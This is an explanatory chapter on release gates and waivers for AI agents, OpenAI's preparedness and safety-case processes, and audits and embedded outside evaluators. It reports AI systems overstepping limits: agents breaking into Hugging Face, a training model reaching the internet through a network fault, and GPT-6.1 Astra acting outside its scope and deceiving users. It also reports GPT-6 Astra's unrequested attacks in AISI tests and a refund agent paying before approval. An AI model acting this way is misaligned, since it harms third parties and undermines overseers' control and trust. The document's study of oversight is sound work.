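A company should be able to release an agent over an objection, because a gate measures only some of what matters. Kovrr agrees and adds that the dangerous overrides are the unrecorded ones. It also recommends that a named person sign the override, because nobody feels responsible for a committee's decision.

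Kovrr wants the person who signs a waiver to be the business owner of the process, because it expects the security department to lose any long dispute over a release. This conflicts with the rule that someone outside the product team should decide, but the conflict mostly disappears once the shop separates corrections from waivers. People with no stake in the release should determine whether the agent paid before it had approval, since that is a question of fact. Whether to accept such payments is a business decision, so the person who signs should be the one who bears the loss. At the shop, that is the finance director, because the head of customer service would benefit from the release while the mistakes were charged to another budget.

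Some losses fall on people outside the company. If an agent discloses a customer's address, the customer suffers most of the harm, and no manager can accept that risk on the customer's behalf. The company should therefore list in advance the failures that no waiver can cover.

A useful waiver lists the failures it covers, limits the damage and expires. The shop could release the agent to 5% of customers for two weeks, with a daily check of every refund above $100. Kovrr prefers to tie the next review to an event, such as a new tool or data source, because after 90 days nobody remembers the details. But such an event may never happen, so the waiver should end on a fixed date or at the first such change, whichever comes sooner. The baseline should then apply again automatically unless somebody signs a renewal, because a forgotten waiver can otherwise become permanent.

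The finance director refuses a waiver for the refund agent because a programmer can add the missing approval check to the refund tool in a day. The check would prevent 11 of the 19 real failures. If nothing else changed, the agent would pass 192 scenarios, two more than the shop requires.

Repairing the agent may also change its other behavior. When a $240 payment fails, the agent might ask for approval, or it might split the amount into three payments of $80, which the block record lists as untested. The shop adds scenarios for split payments to the test and puts the repaired agent through the whole gate again as a new candidate.

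## How frontier developers decide to hold back a model

The shop could settle its dispute by counting, because its rule required 190 passes and the refund agent had 181. Frontier developers rarely have such a simple rule. They have to decide whether a general model could help somebody build a weapon, or whether it will mislead users in situations nobody tested. OpenAI's published rules are one way to organise such decisions, and its releases in 2025 and 2026 show where those rules leave room for judgement.

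### OpenAI's process

The main rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from 15 April 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The following month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

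The framework covers only very large harms, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three abilities that could lead to them: biological and chemical work, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by giving a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

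These thresholds work differently from the shop's 95%. A high score on a test of dangerous abilities is a bad result, and OpenAI must respond by adding safeguards, before release for a model rated High and already during development for one rated Critical. The score doesn't block the release by itself.

The process begins with automated tests. No company can ask a model to build a real weapon, so the tests measure proxies, such as whether the model can solve problems from laboratory work. For each test, OpenAI decides in advance which score suggests that the model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available supporting software, because a determined attacker would try to get the same setup. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since somebody may later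 find a better way to use it.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, or outside evaluators run slower and more expensive studies.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group receives a second report, on the safeguards. It lists the plausible routes to severe harm, the safeguard against each, how well it works, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. These options resemble release, hold and block, but the chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, and the board can reverse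 it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. After more tests, it reported in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

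Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI slowed down by pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, while it strengthened its safeguards. But OpenAI had also promised in the framework to update it before any model reached the Critical level, and it was still writing the update when Astra came close.

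### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for renewable one-year terms. It can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This prevents deadlock and makes it clear who is responsible. However, reviewers may have to oppose the leaders who appoint them.

Under the Federal Reserve's test for effective challenge, the group probably has the expertise, but its independence is doubtful and it can't stop a release. The board can, and its committee can demand reports from the leadership. But the committee doesn't run its own tests, so it may learn of a problem only if somebody tells it.

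Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected breach of the framework or ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG's) recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. A tester could therefore discover that the leadership had released a model against the group's advice. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decision and reasoning. However, when members disagree, the chair decides, and the framework doesn't require a record of the minority's reasons. NASA's formal dissent procedure is stronger in this respect because it takes disagreements to more senior people who can act on them.

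The SAG also depends on whoever runs the tests and writes the reports. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says the team still exists.

Other developers give the decision to different bodies. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares three companies' 2025 policies. Anthropic would escalate high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. At Google DeepMind, a model that reached an "alert threshold" would need a response plan, which corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council would review and approve. On paper, a council's approval is a firmer check than OpenAI's advisory group, but the policy names the councils only as examples, so an outsider cannot tell which ones have to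 agree.

### What triggers a hold, and when the trigger can move

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that developers' policies share. Under these conditions, a company commits to stop development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. Companies write these commitments themselves and can change them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards.

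OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The argument for the exception is that withholding a model protects few people if users can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But every developer can reason this way, and if each stays only slightly safer than the least careful competitor, the standard falls with every careless release. The duty to announce the change is the most useful of the four conditions because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has met it.

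### What OpenAI has to write down

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal duties. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. It also covers manipulation of the public and loss of human control over a model, though OpenAI's methods for measuring both are at an early stage.

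Before accepting a model's risks, OpenAI must document why they are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. For example, a justification that depends on a filter to stop requests for help with cyberattacks would no longer hold if somebody published a reliable way around the filter. Recording these conditions beforehand helps people notice when an assumption has failed and makes it harder to argue later that the assumption never mattered.

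Events that could require a new assessment under the framework include further training that changes what the model can do, a new use or connection that raises the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or OpenAI considers the model similarly safe or safer.

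Both frameworks call for OpenAI to give reasons when it accepts a risk. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests and the reasoning behind its decision for "major deployments", and it issues system cards, which report test results, when a model launches. These promises don't cover a model that never launches. Product teams, by contrast, tend to explain only their decisions to block.

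A company's explanation for holding back a model would show what standard it applied, and people could then ask whether the models already on sale meet that standard. This makes an explanation useful even though the public has less to fear from a model it cannot use.

### A review at each stage

A model can do damage long before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) therefore requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own employees, and another before its release to outsiders.

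During research, OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, so it relies heavily on isolation. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that employees who use a model for practical work can give it access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code. Isolation then protects less, and the company depends more on the model's own behaviour and on software that monitors it.

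The reviews also examine how easy the model is to monitor. A model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it. Training that removes such statements could make a model look better behaved while making it harder to supervise.

Some holds follow an incident rather than a review. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a fault in the network settings to get limited access to the internet. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

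The November post is less definite about who approves each step. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board's committee. The SAG might therefore never review a decision to move a model from research to internal use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, it trusted good test scores and a successful user trial over the doubts of some expert testers.

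The Preparedness Framework, whose second version came out in the same month, would not have stopped the update, nor would any other check limited to catastrophic harm. Flattery is not one of the abilities the framework tracks, and the harm from one flattering conversation is far below its definition of severe.

In its account of the episode, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the user trial looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and let some users try new versions early and comment on them.

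A promise to listen to testers is hard to turn into a rule, because somebody will have doubts about almost every release, and a company that stopped for each of them would release almost nothing. The testers' doubts about GPT-4o were also vague, and none of the tests could confirm or refute them. When doubts are like this, a company could reasonably hold the release for a few days while the testers collect examples and the company writes a test for what they noticed.

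### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the decision later that day in a statement from Saachi Jain (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Jain explained that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work honestly. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* adds that the model sometimes continued without checking with the user and used outside tools and services when doing so could be risky. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

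In other respects, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra, the version in use. It wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own, and gave up less easily. These strengths may be related to its failings, since an agent that keeps working when a task gets difficult will finish more tasks but also meet more situations where it should stop and ask.

Neither failing is one of the dangerous abilities that the Preparedness Framework measures with thresholds. They fit better in its discussion of safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it. A developer can argue there that a model is safe because it consistently follows instructions. The framework gives lying to the user as an example of evidence against that claim, but doesn't state how much lying is too much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the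 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how certain OpenAI has to be that a safeguard works. It therefore concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The table applies the fields of the shop's block record to what OpenAI has made public about GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Field | Public information |
|---|---|
| Candidate and baseline | GPT-6.1 Astra; GPT-6 Astra. No exact version of either |
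| Decision | No public release |
| Rule breached | An unspecified "bar" for scope, authorisation and communication with the user |
| Score | None |
| Failing traces | None, only general descriptions |
| Grader | Internal tests; no method or error rates |
| Evidence against the block | Better writing, more independent work, less laziness |
| Not tested | No information |
| Decided by | OpenAI. Jain explained the decision, but OpenAI did not name who made it |
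| What would lift the block | No stated condition |

OpenAI is investigating the cause of the problems and hopes to reuse the underlying model in later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends. The block therefore applies to GPT-6.1 Astra in its current form, and a repaired version would be a new candidate for release.

Outsiders can check very little of this. They can see that the model was not released and that OpenAI's reasons have stayed broadly consistent. In its November post, OpenAI still cites the model as an example of holding back a release to have more time to meet its safety standards. But outsiders cannot test whether the model exceeds its authority, because they cannot use it.

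The explanation is still believable. A company gains little from announcing that its newest model deceives people, and it could have chosen a less embarrassing reason if it only wanted to hide a commercial delay. But this reasoning about motives can't establish whether the company set the right threshold for release.

OpenAI has some good reasons not to publish everything. Traces could expose weaknesses in its systems, and future models might learn published test scenarios. These reasons don't apply to the number of runs, the share in which each version exceeded its authority, or the highest share OpenAI would have accepted. With those figures, readers could at least see how far the model was from the standard and how much worse it was than the version already in use. Giving outsiders confidential access to the traces is more realistic than publishing them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety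 agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to open some of its internal records to outside evaluators.

### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

Even published figures can be hard to interpret, as two tests of the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, show. OpenAI's own test reportedly found that the model exceeded its authorised scope in 0% of runs. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that the model had completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, was 6.3%.

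AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These separate programs detect and stop dangerous cyber activity. Customers use the model with its safeguards on, so some of the attacks AISI counted might have failed in the public product. But a classifier doesn't change what the model tries to do. AISI's figure is therefore better evidence about the model's tendencies than a test with the classifiers on, which would be better evidence about the risk to the public.

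The tasks matter at least as much. AISI counted supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or a supplier that the target relies on. A model can make such an attack only if the test environment contains something to attack and the model has a reason to try. A test of ordinary office tasks might offer neither, and almost any model would then score 0%. A score of 0% also means little unless the number of runs is reported.

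The results are therefore compatible, and neither estimates how often the model exceeds its authority in normal use. A fair comparison would run the same version on both sets of tasks, with safeguards on and then off. AISI's comparison between the two models is more informative than its 29.2% figure alone, because it suggests the newer model was much more likely to go outside its scope under similar conditions.

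AISI's figures describe a model that OpenAI released, though some press reports attach them to GPT-6.1 Astra. The two are easy to confuse because AISI's results and Astra's cancellation became public on the same day and both concern scope. OpenAI withheld Astra for exceeding its scope while customers were using a model that did so in more than a quarter of AISI's runs. This makes Astra's missing scores more important, because without results from a common test, nobody outside the company can see how much the two models differed.

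### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper applies this to frontier developers but not to companies that build products on their models, so a shop that uses one of those models for its refund agent would not need a safety case.

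A safety case, unlike a list of test scores, has to connect each piece of evidence to a claim. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the main claim might have been that the model will not take harmful actions outside its task. One supporting claim would be that it rarely tries to, with test results as evidence. Another would be that monitoring software stops it when it does try, with results from deliberate attacks on the monitor as evidence. A reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the weakest claim. If the model gives false reports of its work, any part of the argument that relies on those reports fails, even if every score is good.

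The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want it to succeed. They can give some evidence for each claim and still leave out the route by which the harm occurs. For instance, an argument that relied on isolation alone would have failed in July 2026, as soon as OpenAI's agents found a way out. Reviewers need the time and standing to search for what is missing.

On 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of ability brings unpredicted behaviour.

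The proposals on approval go further than the Preparedness Framework. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that several senior managers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

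A veto lets a single reviewer block a run, which stops more unsafe runs but also more safe ones. Suppose each of three reviewers independently recognises 70% of unsafe runs and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones. If one objection is enough, the company stops about 97% of the unsafe runs and 27% of the safe ones. If it takes two objections, the company stops about 78% of the unsafe runs and 3% of the safe ones. In practice the reviewers would read the same documents and work for the same company, so they would often make the same mistakes, and the veto would add less protection than this calculation suggests.

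The veto makes sense for training runs because a pause costs money but the company can resume later, whereas an escaped model may do irreversible damage. It also reduces the influence of reviewers with a stake in the decision, since the head of research may want the run to go ahead but cannot overrule the head of safety.

Some of the proposed holds would be automatic. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run would pause. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. Developers should keep the agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, so that investigators can trust them after an incident.

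The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the release of a model or its use inside the company, so the veto would not have applied to the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The 2025 framework leaves that decision with the leadership. There is a case for extending the veto to releases, because a bad release can also do irreversible harm to people who have no say in the decision.

### Judgement and fixed thresholds

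OpenAI calls its assessments "holistic" in both of its frameworks. The company considers test scores together with everything else it knows, including how reliable the tests are, rather than basing the decision solely on a score threshold fixed in advance.

Fixed thresholds are easier to check and harder to dispute when a launch date is near, but they work only for problems somebody thought to measure. No threshold would have stopped the GPT-4o update, because no launch test measured flattery. A threshold can also reward the wrong behaviour. A model that asks permission before every step would never exceed its scope, but it would be useless for long tasks.

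Relying on judgement lets developers account for new problems and weak tests, but it also lets them excuse a release, as happened with GPT-4o. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was more cautious, but the process allowed the same freedom. Outsiders who see only the outcomes can't tell whether the standard has become stricter or the leadership weighed the evidence differently this time.

A developer can combine fixed thresholds with judgement by letting judgement make a decision stricter but not more lenient. OpenAI already treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold if it cannot rule this out, even without direct evidence, as it did with Astra's cyber abilities in August 2026. It could apply the same principle to behaviour by setting a maximum rate for actions outside the authorised scope and a minimum rate for finished tasks, so that a model could not meet one standard by failing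 the other. A model that missed either would stay blocked, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could still object to one that met both.

The leadership might sometimes want to release a model that failed to meet a limit, for instance because the model fixed a security hole in the version in use. They could do so with a waiver naming the limit, the reason and the person who signed it. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive can accept the remaining risk as part of an ordinary release decision, and the public may not learn that anyone on the advisory group disagreed.

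## Auditing the gate: outside checks and legal duties

An auditor, who may be an employee from another department or an outside firm, has to check whether the company applied the gate to every release, whether each record supports its verdict, and whether the verdicts predict harm in use. These checks are separate because a company can keep careful records of blocked releases and still release versions that never went through the gate, or send every version through a gate that tests the wrong things.

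| Audit | Evidence the auditor needs | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage audit | A list of everything that went live, from a source the gate's owner does not control, and the gate's own records | Releases did not skip the gate |
| Record audit | Manifests, traces, marks and the release rule in force on the day | The company followed its own rule and marked the runs accurately |
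| Outcome audit | Gate results for each version, and what happened to its users | Versions with better results did less harm |

Passing coverage and record audits doesn't prove that a gate is useful. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, might have passed both, because the problem was OpenAI's choice of tests.

### An audit, step by step

Suppose a company makes 600 release decisions in a year, passing 540 releases, blocking 48 and waiving its blocks on the other 12.

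The auditor starts by listing everything that went live. The deployment system's records are better for this than the gate's log, which omits any version that skipped the gate. Live traces are better still if each one carries the identifier of its manifest, because an identifier that appears in live traffic but in no gate record belongs to an unchecked release. Traces also reveal changes that need no deployment, such as an edit to a stored prompt. They won't reveal an agent that a team runs outside the company's systems, but bills from model providers might.

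Next, the auditor draws a random sample of records. The arithmetic is the same as for rare harms in test runs. If 5% of all records had a fault, the probability of finding none in a sample of 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A sample of 59 records without a fault therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a fault rate below 5%. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 records without a fault.

These numbers assume a large set of records. For a company with only 200, a sample of 51 with no faults rules out a fault rate of 5%. A single fault among 59 records raises the upper limit from 5% to almost 8%. An auditor who expects to find one fault should plan to sample 93 records, which would still support a rate below 5%. Adding records only after a fault turns up, until the result looks acceptable, is another form of retrying until a pass.

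These limits also hold only if the auditor notices every fault. An auditor who notices 80% of them can conclude only that the rate is below about 6%. The sample must also be random, and the auditor should draw it after the company has frozen its records, so that nobody can select the clean records or fix the flawed ones.

The auditor reads all 48 blocks and all 12 waivers, and draws a sample of 59 passes. A single sample of 59 from all 600 decisions would be a poor way to check the waivers, because it would contain about one on average, and more than a quarter of such samples would contain none. A sample of blocks alone would reveal some false blocks but no false passes.

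The auditor then recomputes each verdict by applying the release rule in force on the day of the test to the stored marks. A program can do this for all 600 decisions, so this step needs no sampling. A mismatch may come from a typing error, a threshold changed after the score was known, or a waiver recorded as a pass.

Regrading takes much longer. With 200 traces per record, the 119 selected records contain 23,800 traces, and at five minutes each a reviewer would need almost 2,000 hours. Regrading a random sample of 300 traces, with the old marks hidden, takes 25 hours. If the grader is an LLM judge, the auditor will almost certainly find some wrong marks and should compare how often they occur with the error rates in the company's records. A few wrong marks can change a decision only when the score was close to the threshold. If the gate requires 190 passes, one wrongly passed run is enough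 to overturn a release that scored 190, while a release that scored 198 would need nine. The auditor should therefore read every trace behind the decisions closest to the threshold.

Finally, the auditor tries to release a harmless test version without a valid pass. This needs written permission and a copy of the deployment system that no customer can reach. Useful attempts include:

- submitting a version with no gate result
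- changing one line of the prompt after the version has passed
- using a waiver that has expired
- switching off the gate's server, to see whether the release then goes through
- using the emergency route for urgent fixes

One successful attempt to bypass the gate proves that it has a flaw. If every attempt fails, the auditor knows that those methods did not work that day, but another method might.

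### Whether the gate predicts harm

In an outcome audit, the auditor compares each version's gate results with what happened after its release. Serious harm is usually too rare for this comparison. If a version causes one serious incident per 100,000 conversations and handles 20,000 before the next version replaces it, it will most likely cause none. Smaller failures, such as refunds paid before approval, happen more often and give the auditor more cases to compare.

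The main problem is that the company never sees what a blocked candidate would have done in use, and more data doesn't solve it. Suppose a gate releases 80 of 100 candidates, and four of the 80 cause harm. If all 20 blocked candidates would have caused harm, the gate is very good. If only one of them would have, the harm rate is 5% in both groups, and the company could have done as well by choosing at random. The company's records look the same in either case. Lenders have the same problem, because they never learn which rejected applicants would have repaid.

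A company can get partial evidence of how a blocked candidate would behave in use by sending it copies of real requests, giving it test versions of its tools, and showing its replies to no one. This works well for the first reply but less well afterwards, because the customer is responding to a different agent. Candidates released under a waiver also provide evidence, because customers use them. But a company will probably waive its least worrying blocks, so these candidates may look safer than blocked ones in general.

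The auditor can also break a good agent on purpose, for example by deleting the instruction to ask for approval, and see whether the gate blocks it. If the gate blocks 18 of 20 such versions, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its detection rate on planted faults is 70% to 97%.

### Measures to follow over time

Between audits, a company can follow a few figures that need little extra work.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
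|---|---|
| Override rate | Waived blocks divided by all blocks |
| Corrected blocks | Blocks that a review later found to be wrong, divided by all blocks |
| Harmful passes | Releases that passed the gate and then caused harm, per 100 releases |
| Age of open waivers | Days since the company first granted each waiver still in force |

A low override rate may mean that people trust the gate, that managers record waivers as corrections, or that teams have learned to avoid the gate. A high rate is just as ambiguous, as the hospital alerts showed. The rate is also imprecise when there are few blocks. Two waivers out of five blocks is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 77%.

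The share of corrected blocks counts only blocks that somebody disputed. If the review process is slow and unpleasant, developers will stop appealing and the share will fall, even though the gate is no better. Reviewing a few undisputed blocks each quarter gives a fairer estimate of how often the gate is wrong.

The number of known harmful releases that pass the gate depends on how thoroughly the company looks for them. It may rise after the company improves its monitoring, and a gate that blocks every release will bring it to zero.

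The average age of waivers can hide a very old one. If one waiver has been open for 300 days and the company grants nine more, then ten days later the average age is about 40 days. The company should report the age of the oldest waiver and the total number of waivers. It should measure each waiver's age from the day it was first granted, so that renewing a waiver doesn't make it look new.

All four figures become less reliable once managers' bonuses depend on them, because each is easy to improve without making the agent safer.

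### Outside evaluators

An internal auditor works for the same company as the people who want the release. Outsiders are more independent, but they need the company's permission to see anything, and some also depend on it for funding.

Evaluators often get too little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, published in September 2026, reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that laws should require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must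 be.

The type of access outside testers get matters as much as how long they have. OpenAI has given some testers models without their usual safeguards and let others read models' reasoning, which can reveal when a model is hiding its abilities. Both kinds of access help evaluators test a model, but checking whether the company followed its own release rules requires access to decision records and staff.

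In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators could follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models, speak directly to employees, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. With this access, they could do a proper coverage audit and record audit if they chose to.

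AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic funds the consulting firm's work directly, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers published a letter arguing that an independent evaluator should, at a minimum, not belong to a frontier developer, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture would fail the second condition if its deal to promote Anthropic's tools counts as significant business.

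METR takes no payment from AI companies. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it has disclosed other ties to the companies: it uses their models without paying for all the computing power, it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence.

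Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy for assessing critical systems, points out that people with the necessary expertise have probably worked together before. A company could reduce the problem by using several evaluators with different ties. Government bodies are another option, since they don't need the developers' money. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the American and British testing institutes as voluntary too.

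### What followed the promises

METR began working inside Anthropic in October 2026. A month later, OpenAI named four research organisations as its own assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these arrangements differ a great deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
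| Team and duration | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts of earlier runs |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only after telling OpenAI | Researchers who can provide context |
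| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR's terms are the most generous of three levels that Anthropic is developing. SecureBio is on the lowest level, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish, so the public could infer very little from its silence on a subject.

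According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator, while Anthropic chose METR and agreed terms with it.

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak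 to people not on the approved list.

Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction would seriously weaken an audit of OpenAI's release decisions, because a blocked model stays inside the company and the public would read only about models that passed. Transluce will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could at least act on them.

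The other restriction covers information from conversations with OpenAI staff. Apollo may not publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a failed test, Apollo would need a document or OpenAI's confirmation before it could report this. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

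thezvi also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers, METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by reinforcement learning, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce is reviewing the quality of the company's tests. A longer assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, should include information on how test results influence release decisions, which would bring it closest to an audit of the gate.

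Broad access is of limited use to auditors who lack enough time or people. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. An auditor of release records would also need enough people to regrade a fair sample by hand.

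An evaluator with limited access can still write a useful report if it states what it saw. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of a risk report by Anthropic, lists the unpublished evidence it used, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers can then judge which conclusions rest on evidence that nobody else can check. Transluce has promised similar disclosures for OpenAI, including a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

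### What developers promise in writing

An outside auditor can hold a company only to commitments that are specific enough to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Scores for governance, which covers who decides, who can object and who audits, ranged from 7% to 49%, with a median of 20%.

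| Commitment | Result |
|---|---|
| Procedure for deciding whether to go ahead | 10 of 12 companies scored at least 50% |
| People who can challenge management's decisions | 7 of 12 scored 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 7 of 12 scored 0%; the highest score was 50% (Microsoft) |
| External audit | G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, scored 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% |
| No interference with outside evaluators' findings | All 12 scored 0% |

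Most of the companies describe how they make decisions, but few commit to letting anyone check them. The external audits that some promise are narrow. Anthropic's framework provided for roughly yearly reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could find that the company skipped a required test, but not that a test fails to predict harm. OpenAI committed to outside checks of its security controls, but not to an audit of whether it follows its own framework.

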